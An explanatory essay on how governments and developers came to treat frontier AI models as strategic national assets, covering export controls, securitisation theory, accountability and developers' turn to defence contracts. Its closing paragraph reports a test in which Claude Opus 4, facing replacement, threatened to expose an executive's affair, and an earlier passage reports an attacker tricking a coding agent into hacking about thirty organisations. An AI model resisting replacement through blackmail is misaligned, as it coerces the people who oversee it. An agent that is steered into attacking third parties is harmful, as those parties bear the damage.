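# AI models as strategic national assets: how developers sell to defence and government, and what it means for oversight

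## What it means to call an AI model a strategic national asset

A strategic national asset is something a state believes it must secure, control or deny to its rivals because markets alone will not do so. Governments have long treated oil, shipyards and aircraft engines this way, and in the 2020s they began to treat artificial intelligence models the same way, with encouragement from the companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the leading American developers, have all sought defence work, which developers had earlier refused or prohibited. Anthropic then disagreed with the US Department of Defense over the terms of use, and in 2026 the department shut it out of new contracts. The US government has also claimed a growing say over who may use the developers' products and when. By September 2026, advanced AI had gone from commercial software to something people view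 as a strategic national asset, according to *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026).

The label matters for oversight because information about a national asset tends to be classified and decisions about it left to the executive, whereas the developer of an ordinary product has to answer to regulators, courts, reporters and customers who can stop buying it. Observers disagree about whether this secrecy and discretion weaken accountability, and their disagreement is hard to follow without first defining "strategic national asset".

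### Models, weights and hosted access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be unremarkable now. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of export controls on AI, give Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as examples. They estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

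An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and the finished file contains everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without asking the developer. Some companies publish their weights, and these models are called "open-weight". In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file).

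The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private and sell hosted access. A customer sends a task over the internet to a model running on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and receives the answer without ever holding a copy of the model.

A government cannot recall a model's weights once copies exist abroad, but it can order a company to cut off a hosted service. American export controls reached advanced chips in October 2022. A January 2025 rule extended them to model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it before its main obligations took effect. The controls reached hosted access in June 2026, when an export order led Anthropic to disable two models for every user in the world.

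### When is an asset strategic?

"Strategic" is an easy word to abuse. Freymann (2026), in *Critical Conditions*, complains that allied governments call so many things "critical" that they spread scarce resources thin, and the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe had made much the same complaint about "strategic" in "The Logic of Strategic Assets" (2021). They proposed a test. An asset is strategic, on their account, when it needs attention from the highest levels of the state to secure the nation's welfare against competition from other states. They wrote the test as a product:

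strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the share of its costs and benefits that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller. Because of these spillovers, firms and individual agencies, left alone, will invest too little in the asset or part with it too freely. Nationalisation is the degree to which the spillovers stay with the nation and its allies rather than spreading to rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

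Because the factors are multiplied, a score near zero on any one of them makes the overall score low. Wheat is vital, but it needs no special attention from a head of government where many countries sell it and farmers have strong incentives to grow it. A cure for a common disease has enormous spillovers, but every country gains from them, so they give no state an advantage over others.

Ding and Dafoe then sorted strategic assets by type of market failure. Early leads in cumulative-strategic assets compound through scale, learning and high entry costs, so a country that falls behind may not catch up. Infrastructure-strategic assets, such as railways or electricity, raise the performance of a whole economy or military, but their makers capture only a fraction of the gain. Dependency-strategic assets, such as oil, come from a few foreign suppliers who could cut a country off. Ding and Dafoe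 applied the scheme to the Avon, a British jet engine of the 1950s, to the technology rivalry between the United States and Japan in the late 1980s, and to AI.

A frontier model can fall under any of these headings. The cost of training favours whoever is already ahead. Models also have a very wide range of uses. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI identifies scientific discovery, strategic planning and the ability to anticipate events as capabilities that shape the core functions of statecraft. A country with no frontier developer of its own relies on a foreign supply that others can cut off.

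The formula is more useful when applied separately to each thing a government might try to control. The scores below cover an advanced AI chip, the unpublished weights of a frontier model, and a subscription to that model on its developer's servers. They are rough judgements and are not Ding and Dafoe's own.

| | Importance | Externality | Nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chip | High: frontier models need it for training and use | High: the seller does not pay if a rival's military benefits | Fairly high: a physical object, hard to make, that customs officers can stop |
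| Unpublished weights | High, but falling as newer models appear | High: the developer bears only part of the loss from a theft | High while secret, near zero after a leak |
| Hosted subscription | Low for one user, high across an economy | Moderate to high: third parties bear the harm from misuse | Mixed: the home state can end the service, but the benefits go abroad |

Chips have the most consistent scores. Selling one does not give the buyer the knowledge to make another, and a buyer who needs a hundred thousand of them is hard to hide. Their main weakness as a national asset is that most of the best ones are made in Taiwan, so the United States can at best count them as an allied asset.

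Model weights are a harder case. A developer has reason to spend on guarding them only up to their value to its own business, which may be much less than their value to a hostile state. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that preventing theft by a motivated state may be impossible without government help. The externality is therefore strong, but nationalisation depends entirely on keeping the weights secret. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that when the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls.

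A rival can also erode the advantage by building a comparable model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, tested Kimi K3's ability to break into a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole task once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison is not with the products customers get. The American models did lead in this skill in the summer of 2026, but much of the capability behind that lead was about to become free to download.

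A single subscription is small by comparison, but its misuse can still cause significant harm. In 2025 a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state tricked the company's hosted coding agent into attacking roughly thirty organisations, with the agent doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The victims had no part in the transaction between Anthropic and its customer, so the harm to them was a clear externality.

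Whether a subscription to a hosted AI model counts as a national asset depends on the country. Hosted access gives the United States leverage over countries that depend on it, such as France and Britain, but withdrawing it gives them a reason to leave. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. If the comparison holds, the United States loses some of its leverage each time it withdraws a model.

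### What the label does

Ding and Dafoe offer a way to decide whether an asset deserves to be called strategic. Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in the 1990s, concerns what happens when people start calling it that. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the community values. If the audience accepts this, the community comes to treat the issue as "an existential threat to a valued referent object" (Buzan and Wæver's later wording, quoted in Stritzel 2007). That allows exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that ordinary politics would not have allowed. The theory's users call an attempt without the audience's assent a securitising move.

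Securitisation theory is weakest in its account of the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, says the founders gave no clear criterion for telling when an audience has accepted. It also separates moral support from a formal mandate, using the example of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but won the vote in Parliament, which was what he needed. The same distinction applies to AI, because if the officials who sign contracts and issue licences already believe the talk of an AI race, a poll in which voters doubt it is weak evidence about whether securitisation has succeeded.

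The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, applied the theory to frontier AI in June 2026. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* lists some signs: officials and companies refer to models as "capabilities", Britain's AI Safety Institute has become the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart's mandate has shifted towards national security. RUSI accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention, but objects that a small group increasingly decides who may use the models, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

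Developers are among those who describe AI as a national security matter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the submissions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to a White House consultation on AI policy as evidence of how thoroughly the industry had adopted national security language. These companies sell the product whose strategic importance they describe, which is a reason to check their claims but does not prove them false. Securitisation theory treats an issue as a security matter when people agree that it is one, whatever the objective facts, so it cannot distinguish a real danger, such as the attack on thirty organisations, from an inflated one.

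### Buy it, protect it, keep it from others

The phrase "national asset" runs together three claims about what the state should do, and each calls for its own tool.

One claim is that the state should buy the model and use it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (November 2025) argued that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for a broad range of defence needs, mainly because it lacked computing infrastructure and an agile purchasing process. It contrasted this with the close ties between Chinese AI companies and the Chinese military. If that was right, the remedy was faster contracts and more secure servers. The argument does not require secret testing or a ban on foreign customers.

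A government that buys a model also wants uninterrupted service. In the Hudson Institute report *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried observes that a military may see a supplier who reserves the right to suspend service in a crisis as an operational vulnerability, however sincere the supplier's ethics. A government that depends on a model therefore wants a say in the developer's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model.

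Another claim is that the state should protect the model from theft and sabotage. This requires secrecy in a broad sense, including vetted staff, guarded buildings, classified information and limits on what a developer publishes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that private companies hold most frontier systems, that the US government has made no clear commitment to defend them, and that a rival might reasonably conclude that stealing one is worth the risk. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) went further and likened the laboratories working towards advanced general AI to private nuclear facilities, for which disclosure standards are "nowhere near enough".

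Security measures that keep spies away from an AI model also keep inspectors out. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* calls it vital to protect models that developers use internally before release, but also warns that the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers these models may pose.

The last claim is that the state should control who else gets the model. The tool is export control, a licence requirement that lets officials refuse particular buyers or countries. The reasoning resembles what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the chokepoint effect, in which a state at the hub of a network can cut others off from it. Export law was written with goods and technical data in mind, and it is unclear whether it properly covers a service running on American servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority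 plausible and the facts murky.

These aims can conflict. A developer barred from foreign markets has less money to build the next model its own government wants to buy. An army can run an open-weight model on its own machines without depending on the supplier, but no state can deny that model to anyone else. Evidence for one aim is also not evidence for the others. Proof that foreign spies want a company's weights is a good reason to guard its servers, but it doesn't help determine what military uses the company's contract should permit.

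### Accountability as three questions

Each of these tools changes who is in a position to check whom. The definition of accountability used most usefully here comes from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. That gives three questions to put to any arrangement for overseeing AI:

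- Who can obtain the facts?
- Who can judge them?
- Who can impose consequences?

Bovens's definition of accountability is deliberately narrow. Publishing information is not enough, because publication does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. A developer that posts a long safety report has been transparent but may still be accountable to nobody. Consulting people before a decision does not count either, because accountability comes afterwards. The consequences can be fines, a veto, a forced resignation or ruinous publicity, and they need only be possible, even if the forum never imposes them.

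Bovens allows that the body which finds the facts may lack the power to punish. Auditors and ombudsmen, for example, expose failures and leave parliament to act on them. A government testing institute that cannot block a model can therefore be part of a working accountability system if someone with power hears what it found. Security classification can prevent that person from hearing the findings, even when the institute keeps its own access.

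Bovens also accepts self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, but excludes actors who remain free to give whatever account they like. Voluntary testing agreements between developers and governments are borderline, and whether they qualify depends on whether the company can choose what to show or withdraw at will.

The three questions apply to the government as well as the developer, and the answers can move in opposite directions. RUSI's comparison of Europe with the United States shows how. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office published powers to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them, using independent experts if it wishes. The US executive order of June 2026 instead set up a voluntary government preview of models above a classified threshold. Officials may learn a great deal about a model under either system, but only the European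 one lets outsiders read the rules and argue that officials have broken them.

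## 2018 to early 2025: Developers go from refusing military work to seeking it

In 2018 Google's own employees held it to account for its military work, well before any regulator or court took an interest. Google was contributing to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to apply AI to drone video. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded the programme in April 2017 with the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (2017). Drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to help analyse it, starting with the campaign against Islamic State.

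Maven used computer vision, a branch of machine learning that picks out objects in images. People labelled objects in existing footage, engineers trained neural networks on the labelled images, and the software then flagged similar objects in new footage for an analyst to examine. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, described the plan at a 2017 conference covered in the Pentagon article *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The team began with 38 classes of object, and Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said that the United States was in "an AI arms race", but that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

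Google signed its Maven contract in September 2017. According to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), the contract was part of a push into government sales by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal the deal by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. It also reported that executives played the deal down as a $9 million contract but expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

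More than 3,100 Google employees had signed a protest letter when The New York Times reported on it, and the count later passed 4,000. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they told Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. They asked Google to cancel Maven and to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to the text reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). Several employees resigned. On June 1, 2018, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reports that she conceded the backlash had been bad for the company.

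By Bovens's three questions, this was real accountability, though improvised. Employees and reporters got the facts, partly from leaked emails. The employees judged what they learned and could impose a consequence because Google needed engineers who were free to leave. However, their influence did not extend beyond Google. The Intercept (2019) reported that another vendor took on the Maven work, with the approval of Google's internal ethics review. By 2024 the Pentagon credited Maven with helping to find targets for air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

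Google followed the withdrawal that same month with a set of AI principles, which listed four kinds of application it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". The staff had wanted Google to leave warfare technology altogether, but Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The principles might also have allowed software that finds vehicles in drone footage, as Maven's did, since its makers could say that its main purpose was to find objects.

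### A commission makes AI leadership a security matter

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, two months after Google published its principles. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and Robert Work, the founder of Maven, was vice-chair. Its other members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

The commission's final report, in March 2021, warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China had the means and ambition to overtake it. The commissioners wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They asked the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. Congress wrote some of their proposals into its annual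 defence bills.

In the terms of securitisation theory, the audience the commission needed to persuade was the legislators and officials who controlled budgets, and it largely did so before most voters had used a chatbot. Several of its members worked for companies that stood to sell what it recommended buying, so the industry helped to write Washington's case for AI as a security matter several years before the best-known developers adopted that case in public.

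### Four developers rewrite their rules

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their restrictions on military work in just under thirteen months.

| Developer and date | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 10, 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No use of the service to "develop or use weapons"; the military ban is gone |
| Anthropic, June 6, 2024 | No designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons; no provision for governments (2023 policy) | No producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons; Anthropic may tailor the rules for government customers |
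| Meta, November 4, 2024 | No use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Same public wording, with an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 4, 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | No list of excluded uses; likely benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |

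OpenAI did not announce its change, which became public through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The company first said it had rewritten its rules to make them clearer and easier to remember. A spokesperson then added that OpenAI wanted to pursue certain national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement quoted by Verdict, OpenAI said it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" use would have allowed this work.

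The complaint about the old rule is fair, because on a plain reading it kept an army from using ChatGPT for its paperwork. But OpenAI could have added an exception for cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had worked on a paper with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy replaced a clear prohibition with a requirement to follow the law, and that much of warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the narrower wording left OpenAI free to support military command systems as long as it did not work on the weapons themselves. It is unclear how much the old ban restrained anyone, because in 2023 OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it.

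Anthropic instead wrote exceptions. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had applied the same restrictions to every customer. In its *Usage Policy* (2024), the company reserved the right to agree different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judged the safeguards adequate. Anthropic said the exceptions allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including detecting sabotage campaigns and providing early warning of military activity. It limited the exceptions to models at the second level of its own safety scale. In the same announcement, it said its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and "the design or use of weapons" remained. However, the weapons clause in the 2024 policy no longer mentions using weapons, which could matter legally. Both versions of the policy ban "battlefield management applications".

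Meta also kept its public rule against military use, which appeared in its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and again in the terms for Llama 4 in 2025. Between those releases, Deccan Herald reported, it made an exception. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named fourteen companies that would bring Llama to US agencies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents and speed up repairs. Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, a use much closer to combat. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) later extended the offer to allied governments.

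James Manyika and Demis Hassabis signed Google's revision of its AI principles, as Jersey Evening Post (2025) noted. In Google's *Responsible AI*, they cited a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead and that companies sharing their values should help support national security. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 after reportedly promising never to put its technology to military use. *Our AI Principles*, the revised text, does not mention weapons. Google still commits itself to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but outsiders will find it much harder to tell when Google breaks a commitment to weigh benefits against risks than when it builds something it had promised not to build.

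Readers could see what OpenAI and Google had deleted by comparing the old and new pages. The exceptions at Anthropic and Meta are harder to follow because the companies' public policies no longer describe what a government customer may do. That depends on a contract, which the public usually can't read.

### Getting a model onto a classified network

Intelligence analysts needed more than permission to use a model. Customers normally reach hosted models over the public internet, but governments keep classified networks separate from it. The model therefore has to be installed where the data is, on servers that the government has inspected and approved for classified information.

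The Pentagon grades cloud services by "impact level", and level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Approval requires secure buildings, vetted staff and specialised infrastructure. Hays (2024) reports in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* that Microsoft invested for years before its Azure cloud could offer OpenAI's models to defence agencies, and then only for less sensitive information. Amazon had been building a cloud for the intelligence agencies since 2013. A young AI company could start using an approved provider's cloud far sooner than it could get its own approval.

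It also needed software to connect the model to the agency's files without revealing them to the wrong people. Intelligence agencies give analysts only the secrets they need for their jobs. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) explains that training a model on everything would break that rule, because an analyst who works on Iraq could ask it for the names of agents in Asia. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation. The agency keeps its documents in a separate library, and when an analyst asks a question, the software searches only the documents that analyst may read. It passes the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The model's weights do not change, and the system can delete the exchange afterwards.

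In November 2024 Anthropic reached an agreement with Palantir, a data analysis company with long experience of defence work, and Amazon Web Services. Palantir provided the software and Amazon Web Services provided the cloud. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes the intended uses as reviewing documents, finding patterns in large amounts of data and helping officials to make decisions. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

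Under these arrangements, several organisations may each know only part of what happened in any one use. The agency knows what it asked, Palantir knows how its software handled the request, and the developer may know only what its contract permits. Anthropic told customers in its 2024 policy that it would monitor for violations and might suspend offenders. On a classified network, however, its ordinary monitoring staff would have no right to see the questions, and software that deletes each session would leave little for anyone else to review.

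OpenAI's first prominent defence partnership, with Anduril in December 2024, was closer to combat. Anduril, which makes drones and other military systems, would combine OpenAI's models with its own data to help detect, assess and respond to hostile drones. OpenAI described the work as defensive, meant to protect American personnel from air attacks. The Washington Post reported that some OpenAI employees questioned the deal internally, but the company went ahead, unlike Google in 2018.

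### OpenAI's two messages to Washington

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like OpenAI. He proposed a new agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence of a company that broke safety standards. Independent experts would audit the models. Critics suspected that licensing would also keep out smaller competitors, and it might have. The proposal still met all of Bovens's conditions, because the auditors would obtain the facts, the agency would judge them, and losing a licence could close a business.

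Altman gave the US government different advice in The Washington Post in July 2024. Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian governments would, and wanted the United States to lead a coalition to keep democracies ahead. The recommendations included better security against theft, much more investment in data centres and power, and clearer rules on exporting AI.

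The two positions are compatible, since a government can license a company and also help it stay ahead of China. In 2024 Altman still wanted international safety norms and suggested a global body to set them. But his view of the government's role had changed. In 2023 he presented the state mainly as a regulator that might refuse OpenAI permission. A year later he presented it chiefly as a partner that should protect the company's secrets and help get its data centres built, and the party to restrain was a foreign rival. A partner can still regulate, but each refusal then appears to risk losing ground to that rival.

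### Why the developers changed course

Money is the most obvious explanation. Hays describes companies under pressure to show returns on enormous investments, and quotes an investor on the large annual sums that defence contracts can bring. The immediate sums were smaller. Hays counts almost $1 billion in Pentagon contracts to AI companies over two years, but the recipients in the article are specialist contractors, and much of the military's generative AI work still consisted of small projects and tests. The developers mostly wanted a place in a future market. Direct revenue explains Meta's decision least well, because Meta gives Llama away.

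Google gave up Maven in 2018 even though it had expected the contract to bring in $250 million a year. The hope of revenue was therefore not new, but by 2024 companies could pursue it with less fear of losing their engineers. Hays attributes this partly to the layoffs that followed the pandemic, which discouraged employees from protesting. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, also found that staff had limited leverage when Google signed a new Pentagon contract.

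The argument about competition with China has the same timing problem. Work's memo cited "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors" in 2017, and thousands of Google employees were unmoved. By late 2024 the threat was easier to illustrate. Researchers with links to the Chinese military had used Llama 2 to build ChatBIT, which GZERO Media describes as a tool for intelligence analysis, strategic planning and command decisions. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the news broke only days before Meta's announcement. The report probably did not cause Meta's decision, since signing up fourteen partners would have taken longer than that, but it may have affected the timing. ChatBIT is also awkward evidence for Meta's case, because it showed a rival's military interest in AI but was built on Meta's own model.

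Google's revision came about two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that made Americans less confident that they had a comfortable lead. Manyika and Hassabis did not mention DeepSeek or China. Their language about global competition is consistent with R1 having prompted the revision, but does not confirm it.

There is less evidence that the war in Ukraine influenced developers. Russia's invasion in 2022 made clear the military value of cheap drones and commercial software, and OpenAI's agreement with Anduril concerned such drones. But Clegg, Google and Anthropic did not mention the war when they explained their decisions. The war may well have made defence work more respectable among engineers and investors, though nobody has shown that it changed a particular policy.

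Investors became more favourable to defence work, if Hays's sources are right. One venture capitalist traced the change to an essay on "American Dynamism" by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which presented defence technology as work in the national interest. Another investor, Erica Brescia, said that seeking defence contracts had become more socially acceptable in the industry. These recollections come from people with money in AI, and are better evidence of what investors were telling one another than of what motivated OpenAI or Google.

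The product had changed as well. Maven was a tool for one military job, and Google could drop it without affecting the rest of its business. ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose models that can summarise a supply contract or an intelligence report equally well, and some American military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork when OpenAI dropped its ban. Government demand grew too. In October 2024 President Biden's national security memorandum, NSM-25, directed agencies to make more use of frontier models, and Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced defence arrangements within the next six weeks. Some of these must have been under discussion already, but the government's open interest probably made the models easier to sell.

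A change in developers' beliefs is the hardest explanation to test, because the people who profess the new beliefs also profit from them. Hays recalls Altman once saying there were things OpenAI would "never do with the Department of Defense", but by the end of 2024 the company's policy no longer contained any such commitment. Amodei professes a deep belief in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, but he wrote this during a dispute in which Anthropic's loyalty was in question. Conduct that costs a company money is better evidence of conviction. In 2026 Anthropic lost Pentagon business because it would not give up its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which is hard to explain if it wanted only revenue. There is no comparable test for Google or Meta in this period, because the beliefs they announced supported taking the contracts they wanted.

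## 2025: What developers told the US government and what it bought

On February 6, 2025, two days after Google dropped its promise not to build weapons, the White House asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. President Trump had already declared it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI, so companies had good reason to present their requests as ways to serve that goal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all replied in March. Between them, they asked for faster government purchasing, more electricity, the right to train on copyrighted work and protection from state laws.

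### Four replies to the White House

OpenAI put the most emphasis on the threat from China. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and took DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, which quotes Meta's submission, reports that Meta feared Chinese companies would set the standard on which the rest of the world builds. Anthropic (2025) was also concerned about people stealing its models or using AI to make biological weapons. It asked the government to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset". Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions China only in a complaint about patents. Google worried more about foreign regulators and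 American states slowing its work.

| Company | Threat named | Main requests | Position on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Chinese Communist Party set on overtaking the US; DeepSeek | Freedom to train on copyrighted work; easier chip sales to friendly countries; faster security approvals; money for classified models | Offers voluntary federal testing; wants relief from state frontier laws and from liability in return |
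| Anthropic | China and other adversaries; theft of models; biological and cyber misuse | Tighter chip controls; help in securing laboratories; 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027; AI tools throughout government | Wants stronger federal testing, compulsory if evidence shows critical risks; does not ask to override state laws |
| Google | Loss of America's lead; restrictive foreign and state rules | Export rules that burden cloud companies less; freedom to train on public data; more power; open standards in government purchasing | Accepts voluntary federal evaluations; wants state frontier laws overridden, narrow disclosure duties and no liability for customers' misuse |
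| Meta | Chinese companies such as DeepSeek setting the world's AI standard | Support for open models; an executive order declaring AI training fair use | Wants no export controls on open models |

Some of these requests had little to do with defence. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted work whether or not the law allowed it, and that if American companies could not do the same, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer thought it absurd to suggest that America would lose at once if it had to pay for data. The New York Times was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, so a favourable policy would have helped the company even if China had no AI industry.

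The companies disagreed most about chips. The AI diffusion rule, a January 2025 export rule, sorted countries into three tiers and capped how much computing power the middle tier could import. Anthropic wanted the rule tightened. Buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic feared that smugglers would use this allowance. It also wanted to stop sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H20 was worse than the H100 for initial training but very good at generating text, which developers need to do both to run models and to improve them through trial and error. OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but move more countries into the top one and remove the caps. Google complained that the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud companies.

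These positions follow the companies' commercial interests fairly closely. Google rents out computing power around the world. OpenAI's Lehane used a marketing term, "total addressable market", for the world minus China and its few allies. Anthropic sells no chips, so tighter controls would cost it little and would hold back its foreign competitors. Meta, which gives its weights away, told the White House that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race, whereas Anthropic wanted restrictions on "certain model weights". These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but all four companies said they were acting for national security and disagreed about what it required.

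Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in American states that year, and OpenAI proposed a way for companies to gain protection from some state rules. Companies that volunteered would share information with the Commerce Department and let officials test their models. In return they would get an easier path to government contracts and protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. Two years earlier Altman had proposed an agency that could take away a developer's licence. Under the 2025 plan, officials would learn only what participants agreed to show them, and could do no more to a company that stayed out than withhold the benefits. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, but did not present this as a trade. Anthropic made no such request. The dispute over state laws was still unresolved in late 2026.

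OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted the government to be able to test frontier models. OpenAI and Google wanted testing to remain voluntary. Anthropic accepted voluntary testing for the time being, but thought developers "should be required" to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks. It thought the government first needed the means to gather that evidence. Google also proposed that each developer's home government should do the testing and other countries should accept the results. Companies would then avoid repeating tests in dozens of countries, but countries such as France and Japan would rely on American officials to find the faults in American products.

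Google wanted the US government to oppose disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get round a model's protections. It also argued that developers should not be liable for what customers do with their models, because developers often know little about how customers use them. That argument is fair for a model running on the customer's own machines, but weaker for a hosted service whose traffic the developer can monitor. In defence work it has an odd result, because responsibility would pass to an agency whose use of the model is secret.

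Anthropic asked for more disclosure, though mainly to the government. It wanted companies to agree on a common standard for sharing how they develop, test and protect their models, to inform federal officials. Platformer argued that Anthropic framed its safety concerns as national security issues because the administration would accept them in that form. Platformer's writer disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, but his interpretation fits what Anthropic wrote. The risk of this tactic is that an official persuaded that testing matters for security may also decide that the results should be secret.

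Two of the submissions also dealt with restraints on the government itself. Google recommended keeping the existing rules on national security uses of AI, which restricted some uses and required agencies to catalogue and monitor others. Lehane's principles of "democratic AI" included preventing governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens. He proposed giving foreign countries easier access to chips if they adopted democratic principles, but he didn't propose a way of ensuring that the US government followed them.

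### Clark before the House China committee

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, made the company's case to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June. He said the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless it also got safety right (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*).

Clark's best evidence about China came from Anthropic's own tests of models from DeepSeek, a competitor. Anthropic staff put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to the May 2025 version of R1. Specialists had rated all of the questions as concerning. R1 refused four, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12, so the Claude models still answered about half. A member of the committee later overstated this difference by writing that Claude "consistently" refused such requests. In September, Clark told the committee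 in written answers that the R1 models did not have capabilities that would create materially new national security risks (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*).

Clark also told the committee about a failure in his own company's model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had given it the role of an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in such tests, and that America could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. The experiment is a good reason to test every advanced model. It gives less support to the idea that the risk shrinks if an American company builds powerful AI first, since the model that made the threats was American.

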